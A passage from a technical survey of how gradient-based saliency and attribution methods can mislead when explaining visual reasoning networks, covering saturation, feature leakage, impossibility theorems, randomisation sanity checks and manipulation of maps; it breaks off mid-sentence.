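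## Why gradients can miss the parts a relational answer depends on

A correctly computed gradient can still be close to zero on a panel the answer depends on, or large on an irrelevant one. Researchers have documented both errors in ordinary image classifiers. Relational tests add another cause of the first error, because the evidence lies in how two parts of the image compare.

### Saturation

As mentioned earlier, the gradient can be close to zero where an output has levelled off. This levelling-off is called saturation. In the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

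*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)

Suppose a model has a single input, *x*, and its output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, so the plain gradient gives *x* no importance, although the output would be 0 if *x* were 0. Gradient×Input and Guided Backpropagation also give zero. Sarpong and Commey use a smooth version, 1 − *e*^(−5*x*). Its output rises by 0.993 between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, but its slope at *x* = 1 is only 0.034. Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes over that range and recovers the full 0.993.

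Real networks saturate too. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) scaled the brightness of thirty photographs from black to normal and recorded the score that GoogLeNet, a 22-layer object-recognition network, gave its chosen label. The score levelled off for every photograph, and for most of them it did so at about 20% of normal brightness. The logits levelled off as well, so using them instead of probabilities does not avoid the problem.

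In one of their photographs, for example, GoogLeNet's label was "reflex camera", with a probability of 0.994, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out parts of those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.997, so the label did not depend on them. Software scales each map to its own range, so if the pixels that matter have gradients near zero, small gradients elsewhere stand out and make the map misleading rather than empty.

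Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that gradients shrink once a network has learned a feature well and the image is far from the boundary between two labels. If so, gradient maps could be least informative for the answers a visual reasoning network is most confident about. Integrated Gradients did better in their comparison on 150 images, where blacking out its 5,000 top-ranked pixels lowered the score more than blacking out the plain gradient's. They caution that such altered images are often unnatural, which could itself lower the score.

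### A same-different task worked in full

Integrated Gradients repairs saturation by starting from a baseline where the output is low. For a question about sameness, that repair can fail. Let *a* and *b* describe two objects by a single number each, such as their shade on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the score for the answer "same" be

*f*(*a*, *b*) = 1 − (*a* − *b*)²

The score is 1 when the shades match and 0 when one object is black and the other white. Its gradients are

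∂*f*/∂*a* = −2(*a* − *b*) and ∂*f*/∂*b* = 2(*a* − *b*)

At *a* = *b* = 1, the gradients of the score with respect to *a* and *b* are both zero, so a gradient map would be dark on both objects. Yet changing either object changes the answer. Lowering *a* to 0.5 reduces the score to 0.75, and lowering it to 0 reduces the score to 0.

The cause is different from saturation, because the score is not flat around this point. The matching pair lies on the crest of a ridge, where the score falls if either shade moves away from the other, and the slope at the crest is zero. Changing *a* by *h* and *b* by *k* gives

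*f*(1 + *h*, 1 + *k*) = 1 − *h*² + 2*hk* − *k*²

The first-order approximation behind a saliency map keeps only the linear terms in *h* and *k*, and here there are none. The function tests for sameness entirely through the terms the approximation drops. One of these, 2*hk*, cancels the other two when both shades change by the same amount.

Integrated Gradients gives different results for different baselines. From (0, 0), the path to (1, 1) raises both shades at the same rate. They match at every step, both gradients stay at zero, and so do both scores. Completeness still holds, because *f*(1, 1) − *f*(0, 0) = 0. From (0, 1), only *a* changes, and its score is

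∫₀¹ 2(1 − α) dα = 1

while *b* gets 0. From (1, 0), *b* gets 1 and *a* gets 0. A baseline of (0, 0.5) gives *a* a score of 0.5 and *b* a score of −0.25, because for each step along this path raising *b* alone would take it further from *a*.

| Method, at *a* = *b* = 1 | Score for *a* | Score for *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, or Gradient×Input | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, averaging signed gradients | 0 | 0 |
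| SmoothGrad, averaging absolute values, noise of 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Drop in *f* when that input alone is set to 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ablation, in the last row, shows that the score depends on both objects. But its two drops add up to 2, although the original score was only 1, and setting both inputs to 0 at once does not lower the score.

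These numbers are all calculated correctly, but they differ because each method and baseline measures something different. The score depends on the difference between the objects, and neither object has its own share of that difference. A method that gives each object one number has to split the difference into shares anyway, and the baseline determines how.

The gradients in this example are exactly zero because the formula has a smooth peak where the shades match. A trained network's logit does not have to peak there, so its gradients on a matching pair will usually be non-zero, but their size is not guaranteed to reflect how much the answer depends on each object. The example's gradients are also zero only for matching pairs. At (1, 0), where the answer is "different", they are −2 and 2, so a saliency map would be bright on both objects.

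Another formula for the same task can avoid zero gradients. Suppose the two possible shades are −1 and 1. Then *ab* and 1 − ½(*a* − *b*)² both equal 1 for each matching pair and −1 for each mismatched pair. But at (1, 1), both gradients of *ab* are 1, while both gradients of 1 − ½(*a* − *b*)² are 0. Two networks could therefore give identical scores on every image in a test and have completely different maps, because gradients depend on how the score behaves between the test images.

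The problem with the (0, 0) baseline can arise whatever formula the network uses. In a blank image, the two places where objects would be are identical, so a network could reasonably score it as "same". If it gave the blank image the same logit as the matching pair, the Integrated Gradients scores would add up to zero, by completeness. Individual pixels could still have positive and negative scores that cancel, but their total would not measure how much the answer depended on the objects.

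### Scores for pairs of inputs

One response is to score pairs of inputs as well as single ones. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, point out that ordinary attribution scores cannot reveal whether two features interact. They apply Integrated Gradients twice, first to the model and then to the resulting score for each input. For the same-different function with baseline (0, 0), this gives:

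| | with *a* | with *b* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | −½ | ½ | 0 |
| *b* | ½ | −½ | 0 |

The sums are the ordinary Integrated Gradients scores, so the zeros come from effects that cancel. Butler and colleagues generated 500 artificial examples from a formula with known interactions, such as 3*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, and fitted a model to them. The pair scores matched the interactions in the formula, but they still depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 1), *b* never changes, so the score for the pair is zero.

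Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, studied CLIP models, which turn an image and a caption into two vectors and multiply them together to measure their similarity. Every term in the result therefore involves both the image and the caption. An ordinary saliency map can show which image regions affect the similarity, but not which region matches which word. The researchers' method shows these pairings, and with it they found that CLIP models match objects to words and also lower the similarity for mismatches, though much better for some kinds of object than for others.

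Their derivation starts from a combination of four outputs, in which *r* stands for an uninformative reference:

*f*(*a*, *b*) − *f*(*r*, *b*) − *f*(*a*, *r*) + *f*(*r*, *r*)

The result is zero if the two inputs contribute independently. For the same-different function, with *r* = 0, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Calculating it requires no derivatives, which is useful because a network built only from ReLUs and weighted sums has second derivatives of zero almost everywhere.

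Scoring every pair of pixels in a PGM puzzle would produce about 5 billion numbers. Scoring pairs of panels takes much less computation. The eight context panels form 28 pairs, and a researcher could score all of them with 37 forward passes: one with every panel visible, eight with one panel blanked and 28 with two blanked. However, a network trained on complete puzzles may respond oddly to blank panels.

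### Redundant evidence

A same-different answer needs both objects, but other answers have more evidence than they need, and gradients can miss that evidence too. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, their sum is above the cap, so the gradients are zero. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output unchanged, because the other is enough to reach the cap. Neither gradients nor single ablations show that the output depends on these inputs.

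The matrix of squares used as an example earlier has this kind of redundancy. Its bottom row is three, four and a gap, and its right-hand column is also three, four and a gap, so both lines lead to five squares. Suppose a network scores the panel with five squares by

*s* = min(1, *r*₁*r*₂ + *c*₁*c*₂)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ stand for the two visible panels in the bottom row and *c*₁ and *c*₂ for the two in the right-hand column. Each is 1 if the panel is visible and 0 if it is blank. The products mean that continuing a line requires both of its panels. With everything visible, the sum inside the brackets is 2 and the score is 1. Blanking any one of the eight context panels leaves the score at 1, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Of the 28 pairs of context panels, only the four that take one panel from each line reduce the score, and each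 of those reduces it to 0.

Compare this with a network that needs both lines, scoring the answer by *r*₁*r*₂*c*₁*c*₂:

| Test | Either line is enough | Both lines are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, each of the four panels | 0 | 1 |
| Drop in score from blanking one of the four | 0 | 1 |
| Drop from blanking one in each line | 1 | 1 |
| Four-output combination, one panel from each line | −1 | 1 |
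| Integrated Gradients from a blank matrix, each panel | ¼ | ¼ |

Unlike the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients finds the right panels in both cases. But it gives the two networks identical maps, even though only one would still answer correctly with the bottom row erased. The sign of the four-output combination distinguishes them: it is negative when the panels can replace each other and positive when both are required. Both networks use invented scoring rules, chosen to make the effect complete. A trained network might become less confident with one line missing, and single ablations would then show small drops.

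Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to a common definition, under which something is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. When two causes are each sufficient, which philosophers call overdetermination, either one would have produced the effect without the other, so neither meets the definition. Mueller discusses experiments that alter components inside a network, but the argument applies equally to blanking panels.

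Trained networks do contain redundant components. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports experiments with transformers on small tasks. On a sorting task, removing one component from a certain group reduced accuracy by 3.1% on average, while removing the whole group reduced it by 43.8%. These components had high gradient scores, so the gradient did not miss them, but the scores did not distinguish them from components that were individually essential. The result concerns components of a network, and regions of an image may behave differently.

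*Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) used image inputs with two patches, either of which was enough on its own to produce exactly the same output. Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the smallest region that preserves the output, usually settled on one patch and ignored the other. Most other methods highlighted both. Highlighting both is not always a sign of accuracy, because Guided Backpropagation also highlighted a patch that had no effect on the output.

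### Feature leakage

A gradient can also be large where the image contains nothing relevant. Most uses of saliency maps depend on some version of the assumption that pixels with larger gradients are more relevant to a model's prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this assumption in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*.

They first tested it on standard image collections with a measure called DiffROAR. They ranked the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients and made two altered copies of the dataset, one keeping only the top *k*% of pixels in each image and the other keeping only the bottom *k*%. They then trained a new network on each copy and compared the results:

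DiffROAR(*k*) = accuracy with the top *k*% − accuracy with the bottom *k*%

A positive value means the pixels with large gradients are more informative, and a random ranking would give zero on average. Training new networks matters because the original was not trained on images with most of their pixels removed, and might fail on them for that reason alone.

For simple fully connected networks, DiffROAR was positive on photographs of house numbers, but on pictures of clothing the gradient ranking was no better than random. For deep ResNets, DiffROAR was negative on two collections of object photographs when *k* was below 40%, meaning that a new network learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest.

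Shah and colleagues also tested adversarially trained networks, which are trained on images altered slightly to cause mistakes. These networks had consistently positive DiffROAR scores. With 20% of pixels kept, the DenseNet121 architecture scored about −5% after ordinary training and about 15% after adversarial training.

The paper acknowledges a weakness in DiffROAR, which assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original. DiffROAR therefore measures which pixels are informative, and only indirectly which ones the original network used. To remove this doubt, the paper introduces a dataset in which the relevant region is known.

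Each BlockMNIST image has two square blocks, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The null block contains a fixed pattern of lines that is the same for both labels. The signal block is at the top in a random half of the images and at the bottom in the rest. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the null block left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks were not relying on it. Even so, the gradient maps of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

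Shah and colleagues proposed that the maps were showing where digits appear in other images, and named the effect feature leakage. They tested this with BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always at the top. The maps of normally trained networks highlighted the digit and left the null block dark. Since the digits, the pattern and the types of network were the same, this is strong evidence that the digit's changing position caused the error. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and two other methods, one of which covers up patches of the image, also highlighted the null block in BlockMNIST but not in BlockMNIST-Top.

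The gradient correctly reflects the logit's sensitivity here. Digits appear in that half of other images, so adding a faint digit-like stroke to the null block could well move the logit. The mistake is to conclude that the model relied on the block's pattern of lines. Shah and colleagues say that the effect seems natural in hindsight but is misleading when people use a map to find what mattered in one image.

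A simpler dataset makes the effect easy to calculate. Each example has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 or −1 and gives the label, and the other nine are zero. Adding up the first five numbers classifies every example correctly, but the gradient of that sum is 1 at all five positions, whichever one contains the signal. No linear model's gradients can pick out the right position each time, because they are the same for every example. A network with a hidden layer could have gradients that do. When Shah and colleagues trained such a network in the ordinary way, with 10,000 hidden units, it reached 100% accuracy, but its gradients gave equal weight to all five positions. After adversarial training, the same network's gradients picked out the right position.

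They also proved a theorem for a more general version of this dataset, in which each position is a block of numbers with a little noise. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, in the limit of infinitely many units. Earlier work had shown that if training converges in this limit, it reaches a maximum-margin classifier, which makes its least certain correct answer as certain as possible. The theorem states that at least one maximum-margin classifier has gradients of the same non-zero size on every block where the signal could appear, and zero gradients on all the others. It does not show that every trained network becomes such a classifier, and it does not cover deep networks. The evidence that leakage also occurs in deep networks comes from the BlockMNIST experiments.

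Shah and colleagues did not study reasoning tests, but we can reasonably infer that leakage is a risk there too. The correct answer to a matrix puzzle can be in any of the eight answer panels, so every answer panel is sometimes decisive over a whole training set, just as each half of a BlockMNIST image is. If a network processes all sixteen panels together, as Barrett and colleagues' ResNet-50 does, its map might be bright on a rejected panel because the network compared that panel with its choice, or only because correct answers appear there in other puzzles. We cannot tell which from the map alone.

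Scoring each candidate separately, as the Wild Relation Network does, rules out this confusion for logit maps. Leakage could still occur within a panel if the positions of its shapes vary between images. In same-different images, it could highlight empty areas where objects appear in other images. A researcher could check for that by training a second network on images with the objects in fixed places, as in BlockMNIST-Top. Fixing the position of the correct answer would not work as a similar check, because a network could then choose that position every time without using the puzzle.

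Adversarial training is not a simple remedy either, because it produces a different network, usually somewhat less accurate on unaltered images, and a map of that network does not explain the original one.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some of these limits are mathematical, so better attribution methods may not remove them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear. Complete methods share the completeness property of Integrated Gradients. When a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a linear method scores each feature as if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature to different combinations of the others.

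A model with one input shows the main idea. Take an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, and three models that all output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input:

- one rises steadily, with output *x*;
- one rises to 1.5 at *x* = 0.5 and then falls to 1;
- one rises to 1 at *x* = 0.5 and then stays there.

Completeness requires a score of 1 in each case. Yet if each line continued in the same direction past 1, increasing the input slightly would raise the first model's output, lower the second's and leave the third's unchanged. Models that behave identically near the input can also get different scores. A model that starts at 1, falls to 0.5 at *x* = 0.5 and climbs back to 1 gets a score of 0, although it is identical to the steadily rising model between 0.5 and 1.

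The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose someone uses an attribution score to tell apart two ways a model might respond when one feature changes within a certain range, such as its output rising or falling. Whatever rule they use, its worst-case success rates for the two possibilities add up to at most 100%, which a coin flip also achieves. The theorem requires that the baseline extend beyond that range, and that the class of models be varied enough to include simple functions made of straight pieces, as ReLU networks are.

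This is a worst-case result. Integrated Gradients maps can still be correct, but the score cannot justify the conclusion without further knowledge of the model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of three image collections and tested whether attribution scores predicted the effect of changing single pixels by up to 10% of their range. Integrated Gradients, SHAP and the plain gradient all did little better than chance. On simpler tabular data, the plain gradient was sometimes much better than chance. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the changes are small enough, which fits its definition.

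They respond to their own theorem by asking a precise question and evaluating the model repeatedly. For example, they could test whether changing a feature by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%, assuming the output cannot change faster than the input. For one feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such an effect with five random trials, and no false alarms. For ten features changing together, reaching a chance of about 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials, because the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

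Many questions about puzzles take much less computation to answer, because a researcher can specify the change to test. For example, a single forward pass is enough to check whether the network would still choose five squares if the panel with four squares had two instead. The answer is exact, but it applies only to that change.

A more recent theorem concerns sets of models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider features that are strongly correlated, such as income and debt-to-income ratio in data about borrowers. Several equally accurate models may then rely on different features. They prove that no ranking of the features by importance can have all three of these properties:

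- faithful: it agrees with the importance scores of each model;
- stable: it is the same for every model;
- complete: it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

"Complete" here means that the ranking allows no ties, which is different from completeness in Integrated Gradients. If one model relies more on income and an equally good one relies more on the debt ratio, a complete ranking that is the same for both must contradict one of them. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had importance rankings that were unstable when the model was retrained. The paper recommends averaging the scores of at least 25 models, which gives a stable ranking but reports ties between interchangeable features.

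Bilodeau and colleagues prove that having both completeness and linearity does not make a method reliable. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly describe this theorem as proving that the two properties cannot coexist, but Integrated Gradients has both.

Caraker and colleagues' result applies to overall rankings across a set of equally good models, not to one model's map of one image. In the matrix of squares, one network might use the bottom row and another, equally accurate, might use the right-hand column. No single ranking of row against column could then be faithful to both networks, and an average would produce a tie that described neither. Each network's own map could still be accurate.

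## Whether the map reflects the trained model and stays stable

The misleading maps described so far still depended on the network, but some maps barely do. A researcher could have produced much the same map from the image alone. Other maps depend on the network but change almost completely when the image changes imperceptibly.

### Two randomisation tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a tool that marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. An edge detector involves no network or training, yet its output looked strikingly like some methods' maps. The researchers therefore devised two tests of whether a map depends on what a network has learned.

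The first test randomises the network's weights:

1. Make a map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and make the map again.
3. Do the same for the next layer down, and continue until no trained weights are left.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

They ran this in 17 stages on Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, and also ran it on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest trained.

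The second test compares the maps of a network trained on the correct labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2. Training on the shuffled labels continued until the network predicted more than 95% of them. It could do this only by memorising the training images, and it did no better than chance on new ones.

| Method | After randomising the weights | After shuffling the labels |
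|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into patches |
| Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients | Image still visible, signs scrambled | Image still visible, signs change |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still highlighted |

Guided Grad-CAM maps, which combine Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, also barely changed when the weights were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed and the two guided methods failed.

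For Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. Pixel rankings by absolute value stayed similar before and after randomisation, but when they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. In the absolute-value maps, a bird from one photograph remained recognisable after several stages of randomisation. Both methods multiply a gradient by the image or by its difference from a baseline, so the image is visible in the map whatever the gradient is. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of a gradient, its structure still dominated the result, especially in sparse images such as digits on an empty background.

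### How an untrained network can trace edges

Plain gradients can trace edges too, as Adebayo and colleagues showed with a network of one convolutional layer. It slides a single 3×3 filter *w* over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

*S*(*x*) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU( (*w* ∗ *x*)ᵢⱼ )

where *w* ∗ *x* is the filter's output. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units, meaning those with a positive output. It therefore depends only on which of the nine units around the pixel are active. In an area of uniform brightness, all nine are in the same state, so the gradient is the same everywhere. Near an edge, some switch off and the gradient changes.

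A single row of pixels is enough to show this. In this example, the filter multiplies each pixel by 1, its left neighbour by −2 and its right neighbour by 1.5. The row below shows a grey shape on white paper, with more paper on either side.

| | Paper | Paper | Paper | Shape | Shape | Shape | Shape | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
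| Filter output | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −1.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Gradient | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gradient is 0.5 on plain paper and inside the shape, and differs only around the shape's left edge. The right edge does not show up because every unit there stays active, though a mirror-image filter would mark it. The weights are arbitrary, so the outline comes from the drawing and the convolution, not from training. Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks.

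Edge tracing is harder to notice in a line-drawn puzzle than in a photograph. In a photograph, an edge detector also marks grass, fences and curtain folds, which might make a viewer suspicious. In a matrix puzzle, nearly every edge outlines a shape, so a map of edges looks like a map of the relevant shapes.

An edge map can even seem to pick out the right panels. Suppose all the squares in the earlier example matrix are the same size. The length of edge in a panel is then proportional to its number of squares, which averages 2 in the top row, 3 in the middle row and 3.5 in the bottom row. The correct answer panel has five squares, so it has more edge than any of them. In an edge detector's map, the bottom row would therefore have the brightest panels on average and the answer would be brighter still, as if a network had found the answer by continuing the bottom row.

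Two simple checks can show whether the map merely tracks edges in the image. A researcher can run an edge detector on the same puzzle and compare its total for each panel with the map's. The researcher can also use a puzzle in which the number of squares falls from row to row, because an edge detector would then favour the top row.

### The dispute over the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that a method can fail a sanity check because of the task. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map for the trained network highlights it, and an untrained network may also respond mainly to it. The two maps could then look alike even if the method described both networks correctly.

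They built tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect which were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. They also paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a particular group. Guided Backpropagation now passed, as did the plain gradient. In the tasks with two objects, both methods highlighted the object that determined the label.

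Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye from examples. They found the maps accurate, which contrasts with the feature leakage in BlockMNIST, where both methods highlighted an irrelevant block. Still, the examples show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to training. Yona and Greenfeld concluded more broadly that the test may be so easy to pass that it cannot separate good methods from bad ones.

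The same design would work for puzzles. A researcher could train two networks on the same matrices, one to complete them and the other to report whether the top-left panel contains a circle. If a method gave both networks the same map, the tasks would not explain the match, because the second network needs only that one panel.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised both the similarity measurement and the randomisation. Researchers often compare the maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which includes the covariance between matching patches of two images. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, so their similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result in this test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the plain gradient has an advantage unrelated to its accuracy.

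Randomising from the top down also leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the trained lower layers ignore a patch of plain background, the output cannot depend on that patch, whatever the layers above do, so a faithful map should stay dark there. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain dominant. Suppose one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of equal size. Binder and colleagues proved that when a randomly weighted unit above them receives a positive total from the strong group, the chance that the weak group contributes more is at most about 3%. In networks with skip connections, which copy signals past a layer, randomising one layer may change little. In a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits before and after randomising one layer were clearly correlated, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

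Binder and colleagues also compared the methods on 1,000 photographs by blurring each map's 30 highest-scoring patches and measuring how far the network's score fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did substantially better than the plain gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation had ranked below those three in the randomisation test. LRP divides the output among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels, and five of the six researchers had helped to invent it. The researchers acknowledge that partly blurred images are unnatural as well. They agree that a map should depend on the weights, but argue that the randomisation test can only pass or fail a method, not rank it against others.

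Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Their smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps. This made the gradient-based methods look worse, as expected if noise had made them look better in the original test. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so this kind of noise explains only a small part of the differences.

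Their efficient version avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

score = (ξ(after) − ξ(before)) / ξ(before), where ξ = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of pixels whose importance scores fall in the *i*th of several ranges. The entropy ξ is zero if all the scores fall in one range and highest if they are spread evenly across the ranges. Guided Backpropagation now ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. None of the ten methods was consistently best across four combinations of network and image collection. All of them changed to some extent when the weights were randomised, so they all passed when the test was treated as yes-or-no, but their absolute scores were poor.

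The new scores have limits too. Hedström and colleagues measured the reliability of all three versions on a scale from 0 to 1. The revised tests usually scored higher than the original, but none exceeded 0.74. The researchers also warn that the efficient version may depend on the size of the objects in an image. This is likely to affect puzzles. If 95% of a puzzle is blank paper stored as 0, at least 95% of its Gradient×Input map is zero whatever the weights are, which limits how far the entropy can rise.

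Researchers still use the original test, and the order of randomisation still matters. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applies the test to a method that explains distances between images. At the fourth layer, the correlation with the original map was 0.02 when layers were randomised from the top down and −0.18 from the bottom up, but 0.92 when only that layer was randomised.

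Passing the randomisation test shows very little, because a map of fresh random noise would also pass. Failing it is informative if the researcher has randomised the whole network and chosen a task for which the trained and random networks should have different maps. Guided Backpropagation's original failure on digits met only the first condition. A method that fails when both conditions are met cannot be used to explain what a network has learned about a puzzle.

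### Changes that leave the answer the same

Kindermans and colleagues' shifted digits, described earlier, changed some maps without changing the network's output. They also showed how someone could exploit this to give a pixel any chosen Gradient×Input score. Since the shift doesn't affect the gradient, dividing the chosen score by the pixel's derivative and subtracting the pixel's original value gives the shift to apply. They tried to force a misleading map of a digit by using a hand-drawn cat as the shift. Constant shifts didn't affect Guided Backpropagation or the plain gradient, but they affected SmoothGrad whenever they affected the method it averaged.

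Subtracting the average training image from every input can introduce such a shift by accident. For matrix puzzles, that average may contain the panel borders and faint shapes in their usual positions. If two researchers have equivalent networks but only one subtracts the average, their Gradient×Input maps will differ, and they could mistake the difference for a finding about the shapes.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that a network classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered every pixel by up to 8 levels on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The network's answers stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 pixels that the saliency map had ranked most important were still in the top 1,000. This held for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the activity of a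 network's units with their activity on a reference image.

They then searched for the most disruptive changes of the same size, taking 300 small steps to push the importance away from its original location. These changes altered the maps much more than random noise did. In one photograph of a lorry, the map's focus moved to a cloud. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

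Random noise changed which pixels ranked highest but did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps. It is therefore more likely to undermine claims about individual strokes in a puzzle than claims about whole panels. The deliberate changes can undermine both kinds of claim.

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the effect through second derivatives. A small change δ to the image changes the gradient by about *H*δ, where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. For a model with a single unit, *S* = *g*(*w*ᵀ*x*), the relative change in the gradient is *w*ᵀδ × *g*″/*g*′. Changing every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign makes *w*ᵀδ equal to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are equal in size and their squares add up to 1, that sum is the square root of the number of pixels, which is 320 for the 102,400 pixels of a PGM puzzle and 224 for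 a 224×224 grey photograph. Real networks are far more complicated, but Ghorbani and colleagues did find that smaller images were less fragile.

They don't conclude that the methods are broken. The gradient correctly measures sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one, but the network's sensitivity itself changes abruptly between them. It is therefore a mistake to treat a map of one image as a description of how the network handles that kind of image.

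Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and produced maps of their own choosing. Starting from an image *x* and a target map *h*ᵗ, they searched for an altered image *x*′ that made this quantity small:

‖*h*(*x*′) − *h*ᵗ‖² + γ‖*g*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*)‖²

Here *h* is the saliency method, *g* is the network's output and γ sets the balance between matching the target map and preserving the output. ReLUs have zero second derivatives, which would stall the search, so the search used smooth curves in their place and the result was tested on the original network. The test covered 100 photographs for each of six methods, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. Every photograph kept its label and looked almost unchanged, but its map closely resembled the target. For example, a photograph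 of a dog could have the map of a cat, and one target map consisted of the words "this explanation was manipulated".

They trace the problem to curvature. Images that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to it. Where the surface curves strongly, a small change to the image can turn the gradient sharply while leaving the output the same. Calculating the map with smooth functions in place of the ReLUs, or with SmoothGrad, restored the original maps and made new manipulations harder, though not impossible. With the ReLUs replaced, calculating the map takes only one forward and one backward pass, but the map then describes a smoothed version of the network.

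Training can also make networks themselves less sensitive to small changes in the input. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that the saliency maps of such networks show structures in the image more clearly. For a line drawing, however, an edge detector would also produce a map that resembles the image.

Ghorbani and colleagues suggest restricting inputs to a few fixed values as a defence against small pixel changes, which suits puzzles because a program draws them. If a puzzle uses ten evenly spaced levels of grey, neighbouring levels are about 28 brightness steps apart, so rounding each pixel to the nearest level would undo any change of up to 8 steps. This works only if the program doesn't blend greys along the edges of shapes. Rounding also doesn't remove harmless differences in the drawing, such as a square moved by one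 pixel or a slightly thicker outline. A researcher can test for their effect by redrawing the same puzzle several times and checking whether the same panels still rank highest in the saliency map.

### Testing an average map against random networks

Averaging maps over many puzzles removes much of the random variation, but not errors that recur in every puzzle. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) addresses this kind of error. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. In a standard analysis, regions of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for chance findings.

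The paper argues that explanations of neural networks need similar safeguards. Saliency methods and several other techniques can produce plausible results for networks with random weights, so researchers should test their findings against such networks. The procedure is to choose a statistic *T* that summarises the finding, calculate it for the trained network, and repeat the whole analysis on *B* random networks of the same design:

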